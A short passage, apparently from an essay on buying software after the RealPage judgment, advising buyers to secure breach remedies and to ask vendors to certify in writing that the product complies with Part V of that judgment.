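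Each term also needs a remedy for breach, such as a refund or the right to leave without penalty, because a buyer will struggle to prove its losses from a slow refusal form. A large buyer can probably insist on such remedies. A small one may have to sign the vendor's standard contract, but it can ask the vendor to certify in writing that the product meets Part V of the RealPage judgment, much as Willow Bridge would have to under its own settlement. If the vendor declines, the buyer can ask which paragraph prevents it from certifying the product.
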